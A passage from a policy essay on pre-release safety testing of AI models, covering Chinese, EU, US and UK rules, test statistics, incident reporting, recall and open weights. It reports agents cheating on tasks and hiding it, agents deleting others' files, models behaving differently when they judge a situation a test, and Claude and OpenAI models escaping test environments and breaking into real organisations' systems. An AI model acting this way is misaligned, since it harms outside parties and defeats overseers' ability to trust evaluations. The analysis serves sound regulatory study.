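A larger objection is that much of the Chinese test concerns politics. The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the country's image, alongside terrorism and pornography. A chatbot could fail for giving an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. American opponents of pre-release approval fear that officials will use a safety test to punish opinions, as officials in China do. The Chinese system shows that a government can test hundreds of chatbots before launch without stopping the industry's growth, but not that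 those chatbots are safe in the sense that British or American campaigners mean.

China's rules also have a large gap for open-weight models. They apply to services for the public in China, and exempt research and services that the Chinese public cannot use. A Chinese developer can therefore probably publish a model's weights for foreign users without a filing, even if its chatbot in China needs one. The Commons committee is worried about these models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. A developer may have passed China's test on socialist values without anyone having checked how much its model helps with a cyberattack.

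China is planning more rules. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed separate measures for chatbots that imitate human personalities, which would require a further security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. A general AI law has been under discussion for years, and the announcement gave no sign that the filing system would end.

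The table compares these arrangements with the EU's rules for the most capable models.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who tests before release | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: filing for public chatbots | Binding | The company, then the authorities | The Cyberspace Administration, by not accepting the filing |
| EU: models with systemic risk | Binding | The developer; outside evaluators under a voluntary code, with exceptions | No approval needed, but the AI Office can restrict or recall a model |
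| California: SB 53 | Binding | The developer | Nobody; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York: RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | The developer; the state research center also plans tests | Nobody; the state can seek penalties |
| US: CAISI agreements and June order | Voluntary | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody under the scheme, but Commerce has used export controls |
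| US: White House Accord | Voluntary | No set test; companies hire auditors | Only the company |
| US: MONITOR Act | Proposed | Evaluations under a new regulator | The government, by refusing approval |
| US: FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations under a new regulator | The government, if it finds a model dangerous |
| US: SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The government, if it finds a model dangerous |
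| UK: AI Security Institute | Voluntary | The institute, if the developer agrees | Nobody, except under narrower laws such as data protection |

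## What a safety test of a general-purpose model can show

Premise 3 of the argument for a testing duty is that existing tests can show whether a model is safe enough. China's authorities already judge chatbots by test scores, and the three bills in Congress would let the American government block a model after an evaluation. If the tests are poor, neither approach can work well.

### What makes a product test work

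Children under three can choke on small pieces of a toy. When an American laboratory tests a plastic train for that age group, a technician tries to fit it into a metal cylinder 1.25 inches (31.7 mm) wide, about the size of a young child's throat. The train fails if it fits entirely inside in any position. The technician also drops the train, twists and pulls its wheels, and then checks whether any piece that came off fits in the cylinder.

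The test gives a useful answer because it meets five conditions:

1. It deals with a named hazard, choking on a small object.
2. It assumes a defined use, which is play by a child under three, including rough play.
3. Its method is repeatable, so two laboratories testing the same train should get the same result.
4. It has a pass mark, because no piece may fit inside the cylinder.
5. The train in the laboratory represents the trains in the shops.

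A toy that passes the cylinder test can still have lead paint or sharp edges, which have their own tests. The test also missed some choking hazards. Some children choked on balls slightly too wide to fit inside the cylinder, so in 1994 Congress banned balls up to 1.75 inches wide in toys for children under three.

### The same conditions for a chatbot

Some hazards of a chatbot are easy to name, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent or encouraging a teenager to stop eating. But a general-purpose model can do so many things that any list of its hazards will leave some out, whereas a toy company can write a fairly complete list of the ways a plastic train might injure a child.

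The use of a general-purpose model is also hard to define. People turn to the same chatbot to revise for exams, to ask about a rash and for company at night, and a tester may learn little about one use from a good result in another. A companion app sold to schools is easier to test than the model underneath it, because the tester knows who the users are and what they want from the app.

Test results are hard to repeat because a chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random. It can answer a question safely once and dangerously the next time, so testers have to ask it many times and report how often the answers are dangerous. They also have to score the answers reliably. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warns that scoring must capture what the evaluator intended and be hard for the model to game. This is especially difficult with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks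 with tools such as a web browser, because they may find the answer online instead of solving the problem. When NIST searched old test records for this kind of cheating, people checked each case it reported, but the agency acknowledged that it might have missed others.

The dimensions of the small-parts cylinder are public, and a company that designs a toy train to pass the test ends up with a safer train. But a developer that trains a model on published test questions may improve only the model's answers to those questions. Testers therefore keep many of their questions secret, which protects the test but makes it harder for a developer to prepare for it or dispute the result.

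Every copy of a model is identical, so a tester does not have to check for defects that affect only some units, such as a badly glued wheel on a toy. But the tester needs the version, instructions and filters that the public will get, and has to use them as the public will. Testing one agent on its own may not be enough if customers run agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that agents which rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

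### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google, gives an idea of how much repetition matters. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

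The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and variations, the average fell to 85.8%. The best of the five, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Repetition alone explains part of this drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with each try independent of the others, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is still often closer to what users need to know, because they ask more than one question.

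The exam concentrates on weak spots, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries. The results therefore do not mean that the best models get one easy question in seven wrong in everyday use. The exam is also not a safety test, since the importance of a mistake depends on how the model is used. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and such a mistake would matter a great deal if someone photographed a medicine bottle to ask about the dose, but very little if they wanted to count coffee mugs.

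### How many trials are enough

Suppose that testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. The real failure rate may still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the real rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is called the 95% upper bound. If the real failure rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such test runs would have no failures.

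The table applies this rule to a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, the number OpenAI reported in September 2026. It assumes each user has one conversation a week in which the failure could happen.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |
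| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,200 |

The first row uses the size of China's test, which asks a chatbot 300 questions it should refuse. A chatbot that refused all of them could still have a real failure rate of 1%. The pass mark allows 15 failures, and a chatbot that only just passed could have a real failure rate of more than 7%.

Even a model that passed three million trials without a failure could still fail 1,200 times a week. A single failure in those trials would raise the upper bound on its failure rate to about 1.6 in a million. Whether 1,200 failures a week would be acceptable depends on the kind of failure. Giving the wrong date for the Battle of Hastings that often would hardly matter, but encouraging 1,200 people to kill themselves would be a catastrophe.

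Marking three million conversations at one minute each would also take a person 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. Another AI model could mark them much faster, but its mistakes would weaken the result. If it missed one failure in five, three million trials with no recorded failures would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 800,000.

Testers can reduce the number of trials by focusing on conversations where harm is likely. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in crisis, and the failure can happen only in those conversations. To show an overall failure rate below one in a million, testers then need to show a rate below one in 1,000 among crisis conversations, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure instead of three million. This makes serious testing practical, but testers must know every kind of conversation in which the failure can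 occur and how common those conversations are.

### Why test questions differ from real use

The 3/*n* rule applies to real use only if the trials are a random sample of it, and test questions almost never are. Testers write many of them to make a model fail, so the failure rate in a test may be much higher than in ordinary use. It may also be much lower, because test questions are typically short and clearly worded, while a real conversation may continue for months with somebody who is drunk, frightened or leaving out the most important symptom. In the Oxford experiment with medical scenarios, the models did well alone but badly when ordinary people used them.

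Asking a model more questions of the same kind does not establish how it will answer different ones. If testers ask 1,000 questions 3,000 times each, they will have three million answers and know a great deal about how the model handles those 1,000 questions, but they may know almost nothing about how it will handle the next question a user thinks of.

Before release, a developer has no real user conversations with the new model to sample. It can replay conversations that users had with an older model, if its privacy rules allow this, but the users' later messages were replies to the older model. It can also release the new model to a limited group. A million users who each had one relevant conversation a week would produce three million in three weeks. Those conversations would resemble later use far more closely than anything a tester could write, but real people would bear the risk, and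 the developer would still have to notice the failures.

An average over all users would badly understate the danger from deliberate attackers, who choose the questions most likely to work and keep trying. In safety test results published in the company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attacks asking for help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who got an answer might still be unable to make the weapon.

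### Agents that cheat

The same tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan runs 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The results for 20 models vary enormously:

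| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of these differences are too small to rely on. The interval around the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, as Faisal notes, so Gemini 4 Neon may not really be worse. But the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large for any reasonable margin of error to explain. These results give a company choosing an agent to manage its files a good reason to avoid some models.

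Gray Swan marks the results "lower is better" but sets no pass mark, so a regulator would need something more. A result of 8% might be acceptable for an agent that sorts holiday photographs, but hardly for one that pays invoices. The models also rank differently depending on the hazard, which a single safety score for each model would conceal. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

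Other testers have also found that cheating is common. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not disclose it when asked.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In the most famous case of cheating on a product safety test, Volkswagen sold diesel cars for several years with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

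Volkswagen obtained American emissions certificates for cars that emitted more pollution on the road than in the official test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The company admitted the deception in 2015. The EU later added a road test to its own approval procedure.

A similar problem can arise without anyone writing such software on purpose. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa 2023) describes an experiment with simulated organisms that copied themselves inside a computer. To stop them from evolving to copy faster, the researcher tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than their parents. The copying rate in the main population eventually rose anyway, because some mutants stopped copying under the fixed conditions of the test,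 survived it, and then copied quickly everywhere else.

Researchers have found that some AI models behave differently when their written reasoning treats a situation as a test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, adds that agents sometimes reason explicitly about fooling the grader. A model may therefore behave better in tests than it will with users, and testers cannot reliably calculate how much better. Investigators could eventually examine the code of Volkswagen's emissions software, but nobody can yet read a model's parameters well enough to rule out such behaviour.

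More realistic tests reduce the problem. Checking the model's behaviour after release is probably the nearest equivalent to driving the car on the road, although by then the public is already using it.

### AI Impacts' argument against the product safety model

Korzekwa wrote about the simulated organisms for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, as part of a broader argument against treating advanced AI like other products. In outline, it goes like this:

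1. The product safety model prevents harm by allowing only AI that has passed an evaluation out into the world.
2. Testing a finished AI is not a reliable guide to how it will behave in use.
3. Advanced AI can do serious harm while it is still under development.
4. Governments therefore cannot rely on the product safety model to prevent the major risks of advanced AI.

The first premise fits the American toy rule better than it fits medicines, which regulators already control during human trials. Korzekwa admits to not being an expert on product regulation and does not criticise it in general.

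When the essay appeared, much of the evidence for the second premise came from small experimental systems. One program seemed to classify images extremely well, but it had learned to tell which of two databases each image came from by how long the image took to load. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The 2026 results on cheating support the premise much more strongly because they involve models that companies sell.

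Those results also partly answer the objection, since testers discovered the cheating by testing. A test can give good evidence that a model is dangerous even if it cannot prove that another model is safe. A regulator could use such a test to reject the worst models, just as the small-parts test screens out some dangerous toys without guaranteeing that the rest are harmless.

The third premise, which seemed speculative to many people in 2023, gained support in the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies' systems during tests. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on both companies' models also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. A check immediately before release comes too late to prevent harm that happens during testing, which is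 a good reason to start checking earlier. A check before release can still be useful for a companion app that harms people only once they use it.

Korzekwa concludes, more moderately than the essay's title suggests, that rules like those for product safety could be useful alongside others, especially while governments are still learning. That seems right, and four changes to what testers claim or examine would make such rules more useful.

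The simplest change is to make narrower claims. A laboratory cannot know that a model is safe, but it can report that a particular version, with particular filters, gave no instructions for making a nerve agent in 3,000 attempts by skilled chemists. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions and conditions on which each finding depends, and want the finding to lapse automatically when these no longer hold. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an auditor took on trust. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

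Testers can also examine the safeguards around a model. An engineer can test the cut-out that switches off an air fryer when its thermostat fails by disabling the thermostat. Similarly, testers can assume that a model will try to do something harmful and measure how often a filter, a monitoring system or a human supervisor stops it. They do not need to know how the model would behave if left alone. However, the attacks used in the test may be less clever than real ones.

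A third possibility is a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer might use test results to argue that its model cannot plan a serious cyberattack even with expert help, or it might argue that the model can but that safeguards would prevent it from doing so. A safety case can combine evidence that no single test provides, but it can also become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had failed to identify the danger.

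A government or developer can limit use to what testers have examined, much as regulators approve medicines for stated uses. A developer might keep an agent away from bank accounts until it has passed tests on handling money. Such limits are easier to enforce when the developer runs the model on its own servers than when anyone can download it. They also rule out some of the unplanned uses that make a general-purpose model valuable.

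### Hazards without an agreed pass mark

For some hazards, testers can already count events that almost everyone considers bad, such as an agent deleting a file without permission. Legislators then have to decide how many are too many. For other hazards, people disagree about which events are bad.

| Hazard | What testers can measure now | What is still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | How often attacks get past the safeguards | How often is too often, and whether the answers would really help |
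| Hacking | Which systems the model can break into in a controlled test | How much skill is too dangerous to release |
| Agents that cheat or exceed their instructions | The share of runs in which it happens | The acceptable rate for each kind of work |
| Refusing ordinary questions | The share refused | The limit outside China, where it is 5% |
| Flattery | How often the model agrees with a user who is wrong | Where kindness ends and harm begins |
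| Emotional dependence | Hours of use and answers to questionnaires | What counts as dependence, and how much is harmful |

Emotional dependence is the hardest of these to test for. It develops over weeks or months, so a tester cannot find it by asking a chatbot 3,000 questions in an afternoon. The same amount of use can also affect people differently. A widower who talks to a companion app every evening may be less lonely because of it, while a teenager who uses it just as much may be losing her friends.

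Researchers can study dependence on chatbots with trials like those for medicines. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT and were randomly assigned to different kinds of conversation and to text or voice. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. Even after a perfect trial, a regulator would have to decide how much extra loneliness in some users is acceptable in return for comfort to others.

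Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI among the risks that auditors should examine, and it would be a mistake to leave it out because it is hard to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change how employers behave. Employers must publish how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes, but the law doesn't bar them from using the tool, whatever the results.

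A legislator who wants a pass mark for companion apps could start by testing for specific behaviour rather than dependence itself. Testers can count how often an app begs a user not to leave or discourages them from seeing friends, and the law could set a strict limit on both. Gray Swan already tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and "dark patterns" (manipulative tactics), and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on dark patterns. An app could avoid every banned tactic and still become the only thing a lonely teenager talks to, so passing the test would not show that the app is safe for her.

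## When testing must happen: internal use, release, updates and recall

A law that requires a test must also specify when the developer has to run it. EU product law usually applies once a company places a product on the market, which means making it commercially available for the first time. An air fryer company can therefore build fifty prototypes without signing a declaration of conformity for any of them, even if several catch fire.

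Requiring testing before sale suits a product like an air fryer. The company has settled the design by then, so the test covers what people will buy, and an invoice proves the date of sale. Prototypes endanger only the company's staff, whom workplace safety law protects, but once an appliance is sold it is in somebody's kitchen, out of the company's control.

Some laws apply before a product goes on sale because it can already hurt people. A drug company needs permission before it gives a new medicine to volunteers. Under EU machinery law, a factory that builds a press for its own workers has much the same duties as a company that sells presses, because the duties also apply when somebody puts a machine into service.

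### Use inside the company

AI developers use their models before they sell them, often for months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. It also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average.

The version of a model used inside a company is often more dangerous than the version customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change the company's code or start training runs. They argue that AI laws have inherited two assumptions from product regulation: that development ends before use begins, and that the risk comes from outside users.

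The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but covers general-purpose models only once they are on the market. Pistillo thinks this gap is narrower than it looks. The Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duties apply when an internal process is essential to providing such a product or service.

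A developer might use an unreleased model to write the code for its next product. According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. A company would struggle to call work on that scale inessential, though Pistillo still considers the question open.

Laws in California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and to send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively", and that the states receive only the summaries, not the underlying test results.

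Regulators also have trouble finding internal models. Users, journalists and competitors notice when a company sells a chatbot, but a model that only staff use can go unnoticed outside the company. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the government demand a developer's code and model weights, but officials would first have to know that the model existed.

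### Harm during the tests themselves

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic added a fourth case in September.

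All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a mistake in the set-up.

| Model | Released when the test ran? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
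| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not stated | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | No, and no general release planned | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

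"Not stated" means that Anthropic's July account does not give the models' release status at the time. The other two cases still show the problem with a duty that begins at sale, which would have come too late for the early version of Opus 4.6 and would never have applied to the research model.

Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before it releases a model, with the usual safeguards switched off to find out what the model can do. A law that required more of these tests would therefore create more chances for the same accident. That is a good reason to regulate the test environment too, just as drug law regulates clinical trials and the finished medicine. The rules could require a developer to prove that the network is sealed, tell the model which systems it may attack, and have somebody watch the run.

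Sealing the network would not prevent every accident, because some realistic tests need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the British test where the model took unauthorised actions online.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers accidents like these. The Act exempts testing done before a model is on the market or in service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic meant its exercises to be simulations, so a developer in its position could argue that the exemption applied even though the damage was real.

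In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September, after re-running parts of the records with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this serious.

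METR has tried assessing companies at regular intervals instead of testing each model at release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

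Assessments at fixed intervals cover models that will never go on sale. On their own, though, they would miss a powerful model that staff began to use just after an assessment. The law could also require an assessment before staff begin to use a substantially more capable model, which is closer to the machinery rule than to the air fryer rule.

### Changes after the test

To make sure that goods in the shops match the tested sample, product law requires production checks and retesting after a material change, such as new paint on a toy sold in the United States. A developer can alter what an AI model does by changing its weights, instructions, filters or tools, or the computing power it uses for each answer.

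Even at launch, the model tested may not closely match the one released. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's outside testers worked on several unfinished versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, and the testing continued until late June.

A testing duty limited to new models would miss updates like the one OpenAI released for GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when the model was nearly a year old. The update kept the product's name but made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery.

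Car regulators already handle frequent software updates. Under a UN rule that the EU applies to new cars, the manufacturer must have an approved system for managing them. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks whether it affects anything covered by the car's type approval, such as the brakes. If so, the manufacturer may have to go back to the approval authority, whereas an update that only adds a music player needs no approval. This works because engineers can usually tell which software controls the brakes, but they can rarely trace an AI model's behaviour to one part of the model.

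Small changes also add up. Kwon and Casper give the example of an internal system that a company assesses in January and adjusts every day in February. By March it may have very different abilities, even though the company never judged any single change to be material. The EU's code of practice requires developers to update their safety reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gained new tools, but the developer decides which changes are material.

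### "Similarly safe" models

The code exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from outside evaluation, and this exception also affects how much testing an updated model gets. The developer compares the new model with the reference model separately for each systemic risk. To use the exception, the developer must have checked the benchmark scores, foresee no materially different way the new model could cause the harm, and know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would raise the risk.

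The reference model must have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, unless it was on the market before the code was published. The developer must also know the reference model well, which is assumed if the developer built it. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another reference model or apply the full procedure to the new model.

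*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it need not repeat all the work for them. Comparing each new version with a fully assessed model is better than comparing it with the previous version, because many small gains would eventually add up to a noticeable difference.

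The benchmarks are the weak point. A quick test of hacking skill can show that an update has not made a model better at hacking, but it would not have detected GPT-4o's flattery.

### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, American law has also let medical device manufacturers ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device, by submitting a predetermined change control plan. For AI devices, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

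Suppose the plan for a program that looks for tumours in X-rays allows retraining on images from new brands of scanner. The retrained version must find at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients. The company can immediately release a version that finds 96% with an 8% false alarm rate, but it cannot use the plan to release one that finds 94%. If the FDA approved the program only for adults, the plan would not cover using it on children, however well it performed.

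A companion app could have a similar plan. The developer might be allowed to add voices or change the app's instructions if each new version passed the same tests on conversations with users in crisis. Such a plan would not suit a new general-purpose model, because developers train bigger models partly to gain abilities they cannot list in advance.

Britain is moving in the same direction for medical AI. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September by the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, devotes its first chapter to "proportionate lifecycle regulation", in which oversight continues after a product enters the market. The commission's chairs also want to keep out tools that are unsafe, ineffective or "not yet ready", so later monitoring would add to the first check rather than replace it. The MHRA had already published joint principles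 for predetermined change control plans with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023.

### Reporting incidents

Laws on consumer products and on AI both require companies to report some dangers that appear after release.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer products | Information suggesting a serious hazard | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
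| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California: SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

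The deadlines in the EU code start when the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that does not monitor its models may never have to report an incident. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. None of the organisations in the July account had contacted Anthropic, and the two it had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million records for similar cases. Companies that must report incidents involving AI agents should therefore also have to monitor those agents.

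### Rolling back a hosted model

Recalls of physical goods are slow and incomplete because the manufacturer has to find the owners, who then have to respond. In 2017, the CPSC reported that consumers had returned or repaired only about 6% of the recalled products they owned.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can recall it much more effectively. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering version of GPT-4o took about a day and reached every user, whether or not they had heard of the problem. Anthropic cut off all its customers' access to Fable 5 after a single government letter.

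Switching off a model does not undo what it has already done, such as stealing a password. The shutdown can also hurt people who rely on the model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. A regulator that recalled a companion app might have to arrange help for lonely users who suddenly lost it.

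Fast rollback weakens the case for a long approval process when harm builds up gradually and visibly, as with a model that flatters users. It offers little protection when one answer helps somebody make a biological weapon. A sensible testing duty would be stricter about dangers that a rollback cannot repair.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer cannot roll back an open-weight model. A website can delete the file, and cloud companies can refuse to run it, but people who have downloaded the model keep their copies and can pass them on. The developer cannot monitor how people use those copies, and users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

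These are strong reasons to test a capable model more strictly before its developer publishes the weights. The test should also assume that somebody will remove the model's filters, which a tester of a hosted chatbot can count as part of the product. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way before publishing it in August 2025. Its researchers trained versions of the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and judged that even these fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Such a test is therefore practical, although attackers may later find better training methods than the testers had.

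The debate over open weights intensified in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software, which outside developers could study, modify and improve and which now supports most of the internet.

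Anthropic did not sign the letter. In the company's response, chief executive Dario Amodei denied ever calling for a ban and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

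Competitors have reason to be suspicious of this position, because Anthropic sells closed models and loses customers to free ones. The Next Web reports that Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found the list of companies that had not signed "far more interesting" than the list of those that had. The cost of testing could also discourage small developers from publishing their models. Amodei points to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, but a start-up with a very capable model would still have to pay for testing.

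Mishcon de Reya adds that the most instructive incident of the summer, the intrusion at Hugging Face, did not involve open weights. That is a fair warning against treating closed models as safe. But OpenAI could stop running its own models after the intrusion, while the publisher of an open-weight model could not have stopped other people from running their copies.

Customers also benefit because nobody can recall these models. Users of Fable 5 lost access to it because of a letter from Washington. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers will not lose it that way. A law that made every model recallable would take that protection away.

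The most difficult objection is that a national rule would not cover foreign developers. If the United States blocked an American open-weight model because of bad test results, people could still download an equally capable Chinese one, and the rule would have cost American companies business without making anyone much safer. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, with China's participation. Until then, a regulator could judge a model by how much danger it adds to what people can already download. That standard is fairer to the developer, but each new release would raise the baseline and allow the next to be slightly more dangerous.

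A developer could reduce the risk by offering the model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights, so that it discovers some of the problems while it can still switch the model off. But it would learn less about what attackers could do with the weights, because customers of a hosted service cannot freely retrain the model or remove its filters.

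## Testing bodies: independence, payment, competence and access

Premise 4 of the argument for a testing duty is that competent and independent testers are available, or could be. A laboratory that is a separate company may still lack independence if it relies on the developer for its next contract. Even an honest examiner may never get access to the version of the model that customers will use.

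### What independence consists of

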